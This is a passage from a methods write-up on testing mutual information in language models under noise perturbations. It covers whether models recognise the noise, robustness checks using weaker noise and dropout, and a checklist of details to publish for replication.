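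The results do not show that noise makes MI invalid, or that models change their answers because they recognize it. Fornasiere and colleagues tested recognition by perturbing individual sentences and asking the models directly about the perturbation. Liu and colleagues' method perturbs every token, which leaves the model no unperturbed text for comparison. Nobody appears to have tested whether models recognize that kind of noise.

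To check how much its result depends on the probe, a team can repeat the test with weaker noise that the model cannot locate, and with dropout that raises the average loss by the same amount. If the three versions rank the prompts differently, the result depends on the type or strength of the perturbation, so the team should not attribute it to missing knowledge.

### What to publish

Another team needs the following details to repeat the test:

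- **Model and prompts:** the exact model version, number format, prompt template and decoding settings.
- **Data:** the source and size of each set, the cleaning steps, the excluded prompts, and the target with its positive cases.
- **Noise:** its distribution, centre, size, layers and exact site, and whether tokens and layers share one vector.
- **Choice of size:** every value tried, the tolerance, and the accuracy and loss with and without noise.
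- **Draws:** their number, the random seeds, and the rank correlation between repeated estimates.
- **Score:** the formula, the base of the logarithm, any correction or shortened vocabulary, and the method of combining tokens.
- **Results:** the AUROC of MI and each baseline before and after matching, with the matching limits, number of pairs and intervals.
- **Second shift:** the same results for the shifted set held back until the end, whether or not they agree with the first.
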